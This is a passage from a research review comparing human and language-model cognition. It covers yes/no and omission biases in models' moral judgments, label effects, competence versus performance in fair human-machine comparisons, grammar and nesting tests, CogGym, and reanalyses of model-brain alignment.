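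People's acquiescence in surveys biases them toward "yes". Surveys and moral dilemmas differ too much to compare the sizes of the biases directly, but on this evidence people either lack the models' bias toward "no" or have the opposite one.

In a fourth study, the researchers looked for the source of the two biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version post-trained as a chatbot had both biases. The pretrained version had neither, and nor did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Because Centaur was fine-tuned too, fine-tuning in itself can't be the cause. The cause is more likely to be something in what chatbots are trained to do. Maier suggests that training a model toward what its developers and users consider good behaviour induced the biases. The result also fits Itzhak and colleagues' finding that models show little bias before fine-tuning.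 It doesn't rule out their suggestion that pretraining determines the direction of a bias.

### Preferring inaction or preferring "no"

These two biases are easy to confuse because answering no to a proposal usually means doing nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a benchmark of 218 scenarios, each in two versions with the same two possible outcomes. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend knows how to put it down humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's instruction. In the second, the friend will put the deer down unless the driver objects. The table shows the question for each version, plus a third question that is not in the benchmark.

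| Situation | Question | Answer from a preference for inaction | Answer from a pull toward "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend is waiting | Will you have your friend put the deer down? | No | No |
| The friend is about to act | Will you stop your friend? | No | No |
| The friend is about to act | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Yes | No |

The benchmark counts a "no" in both cases as omission bias, because the deer lives in one and dies in the other. Only a question like the third could show whether the model prefers inaction or the word "no".

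Lee and colleagues tested eight models. Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights answered no to both questions in 55.0% of scenarios and yes to both in only 0.9%, so it answered no to about 77% of all questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of double no's, 6.3%, but it answered yes to both questions in 22.7% of scenarios, so it was not especially consistent either. Larger models had less omission bias than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the rate was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and 11.0% for the version with 70 billion.

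These rates are higher than they would be for moral questions in general. The researchers began with 657 pairs and kept only those where a model playing different moral philosophers, such as a utilitarian and a Kantian, reached opposite conclusions. Double no's averaged about 30% across the eight models on the pairs they kept, compared with about 17% on a random selection from all the pairs. No people answered the questions, so the experiment compares models only with one another.

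Asking the models to reason before answering, or to state a moral principle first, reduced the bias. But asking them to give a tentative answer and then argue against it made the bias stronger on average. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that begins with "no" may then justify it. Reasoning and stating a principle also made double yes's more common, so some of the improvement came from replacing one inconsistency with another.

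### What goes into a "yes"

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these influences more thoroughly. The paper is a single-author preprint, but the experiment is large, with 1.35 million trials across 20 dilemmas and ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Huang tested some models with several amounts of reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations. The main comparison uses 18 of the dilemmas because the other two led some models to refuse.

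A model that tends to answer "yes" could be biased toward affirming whatever the question proposes, toward the word "yes" itself, or toward the first option, which is usually "yes" when the prompt offers both answers.

In each dilemma, one course of action does harm or breaks a rule for the greater good. Suppose the course is to tell a lie that will save someone's life. A model that favours the lie should answer yes to "Do you approve?" and no to "Do you oppose?" Let *p*₊ be the probability that it favours the lie when this requires "yes", and *p*₋ the probability when this requires "no". Huang then calculates

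bias = *p*₊ − *p*₋

stance = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

A consistent model has a bias of zero. If a model favours the lie 30% of the time when this requires "yes" and 90% of the time when it requires "no", its bias is −0.6, a strong pull toward "no". Its stance is 0.2, a slight lean toward the lie once that pull is cancelled out.

To separate the word from its position, Huang also changed which of the two words came first. A pull toward a word stays the same when the order changes, while a pull toward a position reverses:

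bias with "yes" first = word + position

bias with "no" first = word − position

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias, −0.91 with "yes" first. It favoured a course of action 91 percentage points less often when this required answering "yes" than when it required "no", so it was answering "no" to almost everything. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this bias, and a preference for the last option accounted for −0.21. With "no" first, the two preferences would oppose each other, and the bias would be −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49. A researcher who tested only one order could therefore have reported either −0.91 or −0.49.

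Changing the order of "yes" and "no" cannot show whether a model prefers the word "yes" or the verdict it expresses. Huang therefore replaced both words with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant "yes" and which came first. Any remaining preference for affirming the question must then be for the verdict itself. The table shows three models without reasoning.

| Model | Bias with "yes" first | Part from the word | Part from the position | Pull toward affirming, with neutral labels |
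|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models had almost no preference for either verdict, so they had no general tendency to reject things. Both gave fewer usable answers than planned, so their figures are less certain. GPT-5.6 Luna would pass the usual test of asking the question both ways and comparing the answers. With neutral labels, though, it was 42 points more likely to favour a course of action when this meant affirming the question. This bias also appeared with other labels, such as 1 and 2, and at every level of reasoning.

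This strong pull does not show up in ordinary yes-no questions. In those questions "yes" always affirms, so the measured effect of the word includes any pull toward the verdict. If Luna is drawn to affirming but averse to the word "yes", the two could cancel. Luna may instead handle labelled options differently from plain yes-no questions, in which case the +0.42 applies only to the labelled format. Huang prefers to see the pull as a hidden bias. On either reading, testing Luna only with yes-no questions would not show how it behaves with labelled ones.

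Luna's bias is also more human-like than Sonnet's. Some people affirm whatever they are asked, agreeing with both a statement and its opposite, and Luna does roughly the same. But Luna's pull of 42 points is far larger than the human tendency to agree. The comparison is loose because no people answered Huang's versions of the questions.

Huang reports that every configuration had at least one statistically significant bias. Each configuration had about a dozen estimates, with no correction for multiple comparisons, so a single small bias could easily be due to chance. The large biases are much too big to be explained that way. Newer models were not consistently less biased than older ones, but Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had only small biases.

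### Close calls and reasoning

A model's bias depends on how close the dilemma is. Huang describes this with the formula

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± *m*)/*s*))

where θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, *m* is how far the form of the question shifts that stance, and *s* is how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other. As an invented example, take a model with a pull toward "no" of 0.4 and an *s* of 0.3. On a dilemma where its stance is 0.1, it favours the course 27% of the time when this requires "yes" and 84% of the time when it requires "no". On a dilemma where its stance is 0.9, the figures are 84% and 99%. The model is equally susceptible in both cases, but its answers differ much less in the second.

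A test made up of easy questions can therefore make a biased model look consistent. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, appeared nearly unbiased on average, but only three of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it, and the formula suggests it had fairly large biases in opposite directions. This matches the multiple-choice results, where models changed their answers mostly when two options were close.

Reasoning reduced the largest biases but did not remove them all. It moved Sonnet 4.5's bias 0.70 closer to zero. Maximum reasoning shrank Claude Sonnet 4.6's pull toward a position from −0.13 to −0.02 but left its pull toward a word in place. Luna's bias on yes-no questions stayed at about −0.08 at every level of reasoning, while its pull toward affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then 0.22. A low reasoning setting may have no effect, because the model may not reason at all. At that setting, Claude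 Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of its answers.

### Labels that reversed a model's preferences

Some earlier conclusions about models' values depended on how the answer options were labelled. In the Moral Machine experiment, people decided whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail, and they tended to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. In 2024 Takemoto gave such scenarios to four models in *The moral machine experiment on large language models* and reported that most of them shared some of these preferences. In each scenario, the model had to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2".

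Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the experiment on the smallest Llama 2 model with 50,000 scenarios and obtained almost the same results. They then replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". The model almost always chose B or gave no valid answer, and its apparent preferences almost entirely reversed. When they put the scenario labelled "Case 2" first, the model strongly preferred "Case 1", whatever that case described.

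Oh and Demberg also found that the features the experiment was meant to compare, such as age, were not spread evenly between the two cases. If, for example, the case that spares the elderly is Case 1 in 60% of scenarios, a model that always answers "Case 1" will spare the elderly 60% of the time and appear to value them more, even though it responds only to the label. After they balanced the scenarios, some models showed no significant preference on several features.

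They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments in this experiment are not valid. That seems right for the small Llama model, whose preferences changed with the labels. It is less clear for larger models, and the models they tested were accurate and fairly robust when one option was plainly better. Their results suggest that labels influence a model most when it has no strong preference, as Huang later found for yes-no questions.

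Models' answers to questionnaires about politics and personality have similar problems. Oh and Demberg cite Röttger and colleagues, who found that models could answer differently when asked directly whether they supported something than when asked how to handle an imagined situation. They also cite Ceron and colleagues, who found that models had trouble with negated statements and gave inconsistent political answers, particularly on divisive topics such as migration. Shu and colleagues found that changing the end of a prompt from "Answer?" to "Answer:" could change a model's replies to questions about its personality. People's survey answers also depend on wording, but a change in punctuation like this would probably not affect them.

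### What does not change with the form

Huang's experiment also gives the best evidence that the answers reflect something more stable. The models rated how acceptable each action was on scales from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, with 24 combinations of scale, wording and direction. A model's stance on a dilemma was its average rating of the action that serves the greater good minus its average rating of the alternative, with both converted to a 0-to-1 scale. If a model's ratings average 7 out of 10 for telling the lie and 4 out of 10 for not telling it, its stance is 0.3.

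Stances varied by about 0.14 between equivalent forms of a question in the typical configuration, on a scale from −1 to 1, while the yes-no bias reached 0.91. Each model also ranked the dilemmas in much the same order regardless of form. Every rating came from a separate conversation, so a model could not have used its earlier ratings to stay consistent.

The models also stated their decisions in their own words, with no options to choose from, and another model recorded which course each reply favoured. Almost all of the 23,035 replies committed to one course. Two recording models from different developers agreed on 99.3% of the replies, and when both recorded a commitment, they always recorded the same course. The decisions agreed well with the graded ratings (median correlation 0.87), and equally well with the stance calculated from the yes-no answers once the biases had cancelled out.

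This is fairly strong evidence that the models' moral answers are not only products of the format. But a correlation shows only that two methods rank the dilemmas similarly, and the methods could still favour different actions in some cases. The dilemmas are also well known, and Huang accepts that the models may have seen them in training, so some of the consistency could come from existing discussions of them. A model that rates the same 20 stories consistently might still respond erratically if the stories changed.

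Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, asked 22 models about dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang leader to save the gang's hostages, then added details that affect people's judgments. One version spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third made the victim a relative or friend. To keep the form of the question from affecting the result, they averaged over three ways of asking, both orders of the options and ten repetitions.

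Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. A group of 132 people who answered 20 of the dilemmas shifted in the same direction by similar amounts. People responded most to a personal relationship, which raised their willingness to break the rule by 12.2 points, compared with 10.5 for vivid suffering and 8.3 for explicit benefits, while most models responded most to explicit benefits. These shifts are much smaller than the 91-point shift that the form of a yes-no question caused in Sonnet 4.5, though the two experiments used different dilemmas.

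A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was a poor guide to whether it would respond to the added details as they did. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, and a small model based on Mistral agreed on only 35%. Yet for two of the three kinds of detail, the small model's answers changed more like people's answers than GPT-4o mini's did. These comparisons are rough because there were only 20 dilemmas, but they suggest that a model can give the same verdicts as people without weighing the reasons in the same way.

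## Have people and models been tested on equal terms?

Many researchers who compare people with models have given them different tests, as Hou and colleagues did for CogBattery, and others have tested no people. When the tests differ, that may explain a difference in scores. Psychologists who study infants and animals handle this problem with a distinction from linguistics.

### Competence and performance

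In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what they do when they use it. Someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Most people struggle with "The cheese that the mouse that the cat chased ate was stale", although it only repeats a pattern that gives them no trouble in "The mouse that the cat chased escaped". The usual explanation is that they run out of memory. By contrast, an English speaker who can't understand Mandarin lacks the knowledge itself.

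Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish performance from competence in machines, as they do in infants and animals. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. Puppet shows avoid this problem because a baby only has to look, and babies stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on something. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, perhaps because of their vocal tracts, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky American Sign Language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar.

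Some linguists use the distinction between competence and performance to dismiss language models. Written text is a record of performance, so a network trained on it might capture how people use language without the knowledge behind it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) suggests this dismissal may be premature, because researchers can control what a network learns from and intervene on its internal states. Another objection is that a language model may have no competence separate from its performance. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines both terms without referring to knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. By this definition, a calculator with a broken display is still competent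 at addition.

### What a fair comparison requires

Firestone calls a comparison species-fair if it takes into account the constraints on each kind of system. He describes three ways to make comparisons species-fair, using examples from computer vision.

One way to test people and models on equal terms is to give the models human limits. Changes too small for people to notice can make an image-recognition network label a photograph of a daisy as a jaguar. Researchers call such altered pictures adversarial images. The network receives the exact value of every pixel, while people see the picture on a screen, through eyes that blur fine detail. Elsayed and colleagues looked for alterations that would still fool networks when the picture first passed through a model of the human retina. To make the networks label a cat as a dog, the alterations had to add doglike features, and people who saw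 the picture briefly also took it for a dog. Part of the original difference between people and networks therefore came from the eye, not from later processing.

The reverse is to give people the machine's limits, as Zhou and Firestone did in the experiments described below.

Sometimes, though, a fair test has to be different for people and models. Ullman and colleagues showed people and networks small patches cut from photographs. People's accuracy fell sharply once a patch shrank below a critical size, while the networks' accuracy declined gradually. This seemed to show that people depend on distinct features in a way that networks do not. But the researchers had chosen the patches by testing people. When Christina Funke and colleagues chose patches by testing a network, the network's accuracy fell just as sharply. People and networks still relied on different patches, but this difference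 is smaller than the one Ullman's results had suggested.

### Images that only machines recognise

Some adversarial images look like meaningless patterns to people, but a network confidently labels them as familiar objects. Firestone describes one with black, white and grey bars on a swirling background, which a network labelled "crossword puzzle". A person would probably say it showed nothing in particular. The network could not give that answer because it had to choose from a fixed list of labels.

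Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, gave people a similar constraint. In eight experiments on five sets of adversarial images, participants had to choose between the network's label and others. They chose the network's label more often than chance, even for images that earlier researchers had called totally unrecognisable to people.

A reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement was weak and varied greatly between participants and between images. It seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. The agreement also depended on the choice of images and labels, and fell to near chance in experiments that controlled for such choices. Even when several networks confidently gave an image the same label, people seldom agreed with them, especially if another label also fitted something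 visible in the image.

The reply is good evidence that people and networks do not see these images in much the same way. It does not affect Firestone's point that the original comparison was unfair because people could say "nothing" and the networks could not. Language models often face the same restriction. In the Moral Machine experiment, for example, Takemoto's models had to choose between two cases even if they had no preference.

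### Can models tell good grammar from bad?

The same problem arises when researchers ask language models about grammar. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) and an early version of ChatGPT. They chose eight grammatical constructions and wrote or collected ten sentences for each, five grammatical and five not. They asked each model ten times whether each sentence was grammatically correct in English, which gave 2,400 answers. Eighty native speakers judged the same sentences, ten per construction.

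When Dentella and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, the models were right 57.2% of the time, slightly better than chance. They answered "yes" to 74.7% of the questions, and davinci3 did so to 89.1%, which made it look almost perfect on grammatical sentences and very poor on ungrammatical ones. None of the models beat chance on ungrammatical sentences, while people were well above chance on both kinds. The models also changed their answers when the researchers repeated a question, and unlike people they did not become more consistent with repetition. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

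Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that the question tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means as well as whether it knows grammar. Many people speak a language well without being able to describe its rules. Hu and colleagues therefore gave each sentence a partner that differed only in the relevant point of grammar, and compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the two. "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" would make such a pair. The measure is surprisal, which is the pretraining penalty added up over the sentence:

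surprisal = −log *p*₁ − log *p*₂ − … − log *p*ₙ

Suppose a model gives "has" a probability of 0.2 after "Every child" and gives "have" 0.002, and each of the other words has the same probability in both sentences. The ungrammatical sentence has a surprisal 4.6 higher, using natural logarithms. The model passes if the grammatical sentence has the lower surprisal, regardless of how it would answer a direct question about which sentence is grammatical.

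Hu and colleagues also repeated the original task with the exact instructions that people had seen, which asked for "C" if the sentence was correct and "N" if not. Dentella and colleagues had let the models reply freely.

| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Free reply about one sentence | 57.2% correct, with a strong lean toward "yes" | Not tested this way |
| "C" or "N" about one sentence | davinci2 and davinci3 near chance; GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 better than people | Well above chance overall |
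| Probabilities of paired sentences | Perfect or nearly so on seven of the eight constructions | Not tested this way |

With the human instructions, the lean toward "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci2. In the paired test, the models did badly only on centre embedding, the kind of nesting in the sentence about the cheese. People did badly on it too, with 47.1% correct. Surprisal also predicted which sentences people would accept, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3. It accounted for roughly half of the variation between sentences.

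Some model answers counted as errors may have been correct. Dentella and colleagues marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" and similar sentences as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted them. Some participants also accepted "themselves" as a singular pronoun, as many English speakers do.

This is a strong reply, but the paired test creates a new imbalance. Models only have to rank two sentences, while people had to decide whether a single sentence was acceptable. A model could rank every pair correctly and still have no boundary between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which is what Dentella and colleagues were asking about. A fair comparison would have people choose between the paired sentences too. The difference in instructions also doesn't explain why davinci2 and davinci3 failed, because they stayed near chance when they received the human instructions. They seem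 to have learned which sentences were more likely without being able to use this to judge whether a sentence was acceptable, as GPT-4 could.

Chatbots' answers are unstable partly because of how they write. Dentella and colleagues estimated that a chatbot's answer differed from its previous answer to the same question 18% to 26% of the time. A program picks each word at random according to the network's probabilities. If the network gave "yes" a constant probability of 0.87, two successive answers would differ 2 × 0.87 × 0.13 = 23% of the time. People judged the same sentences ten times in about nine minutes, so they could remember their earlier answers, which may be why they became more consistent. Dentella and colleagues argue that chance should affect a model's wording but not whether it answers yes or no. That seems fair, since random selection doesn't explain why the network gave some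 probability to both answers for a simple sentence.

The bias toward answering "yes" varies between language models. The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* found that it tended to be weaker in newer models, and the Claude models in Huang's study leaned heavily toward "no" on moral questions.

### Nested sentences

In a dispute about nested sentences, the comparison was unfair because people and models received different amounts of practice. In "The keys that the man beside the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "holds" has to agree with "man" rather than the closer plural "cabinets", and "are" has to agree with "keys", several words earlier. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did.

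Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback before the test, whereas the models had received the sentences with no explanation of the task. In 2023 he repeated the test with a few examples in the models' prompt, to match the people's preparation. The models then did as well as people or better, including on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

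The examples more likely showed the models what the task was than taught them the grammar. The training presumably did the same for people. A few examples are very little to learn a grammatical rule from, and the models also succeeded on sentences more deeply nested than those in the human test. Lampinen's result removes a piece of evidence that people and models process nested sentences differently, but it does not show that they process them alike, since a model has the whole sentence available while a listener has to remember its beginning.

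### Anthropocentric bias

Anthropomorphic bias is the tendency to see human qualities in a machine without good evidence. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers have neglected the opposite mistake, which they call anthropocentric bias: holding models to human standards without justifying those standards. They describe two forms of it.

The first, auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability that the test was meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf list three kinds of obstacle that can hide an ability:

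- Task demands are requirements of the test that have nothing to do with the ability. Having to give a verdict on a sentence is one. Hu and Frank (2024) found that models often did better when researchers compared the probabilities of paired sentences than when they asked which sentence was better.
- Limits on computation apply when a model has too few steps in which to work out an answer. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing as often as the user allows. In a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big, it first favoured "jars" as the missing word. With more steps, it favoured "glow sticks".
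- Interference occurs when another process inside the network gets in the way. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2, can develop a general method while still holding answers they memorised earlier. Their accuracy on new sums stays low until further training removes the memorised answers.

The arithmetic networks are the clearest case of hidden ability, because researchers found the general method inside a network that was still failing the test. Nobody has looked inside most language models for such a method, and researchers infer the hidden ability from better results on another test.

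Millière and Rathkopf call the second form mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks a real ability because it works differently from people. They argue that a network with a general method of addition is competent at addition even if no person uses that method, whereas a network that only looks up memorised sums is not.

This is a good argument about whether models have abilities, but it matters less to the claim that models and people share cognition, because that claim depends on whether they use similar methods. Someone can agree that a model adds competently and still conclude, from its unusual method, that it does not add as people do.

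A related mistake is to overrate people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring other systems against an inflated idea of human ability. In the grammar dispute, for example, the models' trouble with centre embedding would have looked unique to machines if researchers had assumed that people judge every construction correctly, but people scored 47.1% on it.

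### When is "mere performance" a good explanation?

Dentella and colleagues anticipated the objection that their test was unsuitable for language models. They replied that if critics can dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, no result could count against the claim that models have human-like language abilities.

Anyone who blames a model's failure on an unfair test should name the obstacle and predict that the ability will appear when it is removed. For example, they could say that the model knows grammar but cannot state a verdict, so its probabilities will favour the grammatical sentence. That prediction could turn out to be wrong, whereas simply calling the test unfair gives us nothing to check. The table applies this rule to five failures.

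| Failure | Suspected obstacle | Result when researchers removed or reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts on grammar | Having to state a verdict | Models preferred the grammatical sentence on seven of eight constructions |
| Wrong verbs in nested sentences | No practice | Models matched or beat people |
| Wrong answers about the letters in a word | Tokens that hide the letters | Random strings, which have smaller tokens, were sometimes easier, but in most comparisons there was no reliable difference |
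| False alarms on the 2-back task | Misunderstanding the task | Models that passed a basic check had about as many excess false alarms |
| Failure to reverse a learned ranking | Having to recall it from the weights | Models improved with the sentences in the prompt but still did worse than people |

Unequal testing largely explains the models' failures on grammar and nested sentences, but only part of their failures on letters and the ranking. It did not explain their failure on the 2-back task, though a stricter check might still show that it does.

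A test that removes an obstacle for models must not also supply the ability it is meant to measure. Calderon and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which removed the need to recall an answer but also put the answer in the prompt. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a harder case, in which models complete patterns of letters. Models solved these puzzles about as well as people with the ordinary alphabet but did worse when researchers shuffled its order. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) took this as evidence that the models could not reason by analogy in general. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting along the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool such as a program. If so, a model with such a tool should do well again. That result would be good evidence for their explanation if the program only counted, but not if it searched for the solution.

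People often get this kind of allowance by default. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that nobody takes the Linda problem as proof that people cannot judge combined probabilities. Psychologists say that people use a shortcut that fails in that setting. Similarly, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Early or small language models often made the same mistake. If this mistake does not show that a person lacks the knowledge, it does not by itself show that a model does.

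Performance constraints can be informative in themselves. Limited memory is a performance constraint in Chomsky's sense, but it is also one of the most studied features of the human mind, and a system without it differs from people in an important way. A model that never runs out of memory for a sentence, but changes its answer when the letter beside an option changes, has different constraints from ours. Explaining a quirk as a performance error may preserve the claim that a model has some ability, but it doesn't show that the model uses that ability as people do.

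### Differences that remain under fairer conditions

Firestone gives an example from vision that he thinks can't be explained by an unfair test. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge simple relations between shapes. The networks easily learned whether two shapes were touching, but stayed at or near chance on whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Human limits can't explain this gap, because people did better, and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from. Kim and colleagues concluded that networks that process an image in a single forward pass are fundamentally unable to learn such relations efficiently and robustly. That conclusion may have been too strong. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) found that feedback connections, which such networks lack,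 might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks after all. So even when a test is fair, a failure may be specific to the networks tested rather than shared by all networks of that kind.

For language, one of the best candidates for an equal test is an experiment that measures how easily a model learns, without asking it questions. Many linguists think that people are born with biases that make some imaginable languages impossible for them to learn naturally. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla trained copies of GPT-2, a small model design from 2019, on text in nine languages and on altered versions of each. One alteration reversed the order of the words after a certain point in every sentence. Another placed a marker three tokens after each verb, a rule that depends on counting and ignores sentence structure. They measured perplexity on new text during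 training. In most cases GPT-2 learned the altered language as easily as the real one, and sometimes more easily.

The test had no confusing question or unfamiliar answer format that could explain this result. The result depends on perplexity being a good measure of how easily a model learns, as the researchers acknowledge, and an earlier study by Kallini and colleagues, which used only English, found that GPT-2 learned English more easily than altered versions of it. No people tried to learn the altered languages, so the claim about people rests on linguistic theory and on the fact that no known language works this way. Still, anyone who attributes the result to performance alone would have to identify what hid the model's preference for human languages, and it is not obvious what that could be.

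*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study and the largest attempt to test people and models alike. It converted 258 psychology experiments from 100 papers into a common format, from which a program produces both a web page for people and a prompt for models, so both get closely matched instructions, materials and possible answers. The experiments cover everyday reasoning, such as how much to blame each of several people for an accident, and many have no correct answer. The study tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, running each one ten times on every question.

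They compared the models' average answers with people's using R², the square of the correlation, where 1 means that the two averages rise and fall together perfectly. As a benchmark, they measured how well the answers from half of the participants matched those from the other half.

| Type of experiment | Best model and people | Two halves of the people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
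| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger and newer models came closer to people, but they improved much more slowly than they did on tests of mathematics and coding. Differences between the instructions given to people and to models can't easily explain a gap of this size.

Identical conditions are not always fair, however. Every model received the same prompt with its default settings, so CogGym would miss any ability that appears only with the kind of preparation Lampinen gave his models. The human standard is also demanding because it uses the average of half the participants in an experiment, which smooths out individual oddities. A single person would match the group's average less well than another group would. Wu and colleagues note that a model's repeated answers vary little, so ten runs of one model may be more like one person answering ten times than like ten people. Comparing each model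 with individual participants as well would show how much of the gap remains.

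## If model and brain representations look alike, why do the errors differ?

CogGym compared people and models only by their answers. Other researchers have compared their internal activity, and have often found that the same text produces similar patterns in a language model and in a human brain. This seems to conflict with the quirks described in the earlier sections, since one might expect systems that represent a sentence similarly to make similar mistakes about it.

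### Predicting brain activity from a model

In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) used the same method to test how well each of 43 models could predict three sets of brain recordings. One set came from volunteers who read short passages in an fMRI scanner, which measures blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Another came from volunteers who listened to stories in a scanner. For the third, electrodes recorded directly from the brain while volunteers read single sentences.

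1. They gave the model the text that the people had read or heard and recorded the network's internal state at each layer. In GPT-2 XL, the model that did best, this is a list of 1,600 numbers for every token.
2. They used part of the text to fit a linear map from the model to the brain. For each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, a program chose weights that brought a weighted sum of the model's numbers as close as possible to the measured activity.
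3. They applied these weights to text they had held back, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and the measured activity.
4. They divided this correlation by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best correlation that any predictor could reach with such noisy recordings.

In symbols, if the model's state consists of the numbers *a*₁ to *a*₁₆₀₀,

predicted activity = *w*₀ + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₁₆₀₀*a*₁₆₀₀

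score = correlation on held-out text / noise ceiling

A correlation of 0.24 with a ceiling of 0.32 gives a score of 75%. Testing on held-out text is essential because one of the passage experiments had only 384 sentences. With 1,600 weights, a program can match 384 measurements perfectly even if the model's numbers are unrelated to the measurements.

GPT-2 XL scored close to 100% of the ceiling on the passages and the single sentences, and 32% on the stories. The ceilings were low, at correlations of about 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the sentences and 0.20 for the stories, so a score of 100% on the passages means the model explained about a tenth of the variation in the recordings. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to fit the brain better (correlation 0.44), which Schrimpf and colleagues took as strong evidence that the brain's language system is itself optimised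 for prediction. Networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, also scored well above chance, and the researchers inferred that the design of the network contributes to the fit.

In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) studied nine people as they listened to a story. They reported that brains and models both predict the next word before it arrives, compare that prediction with the actual word, and represent words according to their context. These claims are about processes, so if correct, they would be some of the best evidence for shared cognition.

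### How much of the fit comes from simple features?

In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used and found simpler explanations for much of the fit. One is that Schrimpf and colleagues had chosen the held-out text at random, so sentences from the same passage could appear in both the training and held-out data. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a few seconds later, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so the recordings for nearby sentences partly predict the recording for a held-out one.

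To measure this effect, Hadidi and colleagues built a predictor that contained no information about the words and only gave similar values to moments close together in the same passage, sentence or story. With the random split, it did about as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three sets of recordings. When the researchers held back whole passages instead, this predictor necessarily scored zero, and GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero. The link between next-word prediction and brain fit was no longer reliable among models that take context into account.

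The researchers then examined what remained of GPT-2 XL's fit. They used the position of a word or sentence in the text, the rate at which words arrived, and, for the passages, vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. They calculated how much of GPT-2 XL's prediction these features covered:

share covered = 1 − (variation explained by both − variation explained by simple features) / variation explained by GPT-2 XL

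In an invented example, the simple features explain 3.5% of the variation, GPT-2 XL explains 4%, and both together explain 4.5%. GPT-2 XL adds one percentage point to what the simple features explain, which is a quarter of its 4%, so the simple features account for the other 75% of its fit. In the real data, they accounted for over 85% of its fit on the passages, over 80% on the single sentences and nearly 100% on the stories. Position and word rate alone accounted for more than 98% of the fit of a network with random weights, so its score is not evidence that the network's design is brain-like.

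The table shows how much of the variation in brain activity each predictor explained in the two passage experiments, with whole passages held back for testing. The figures come from *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis by much the same team.

| Predictor | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 1.34% | 3.14% |
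| Position, length and one fixed vector per word | 2.48% | 3.95% |
| GPT-2 XL | 3.15% | 3.71% |

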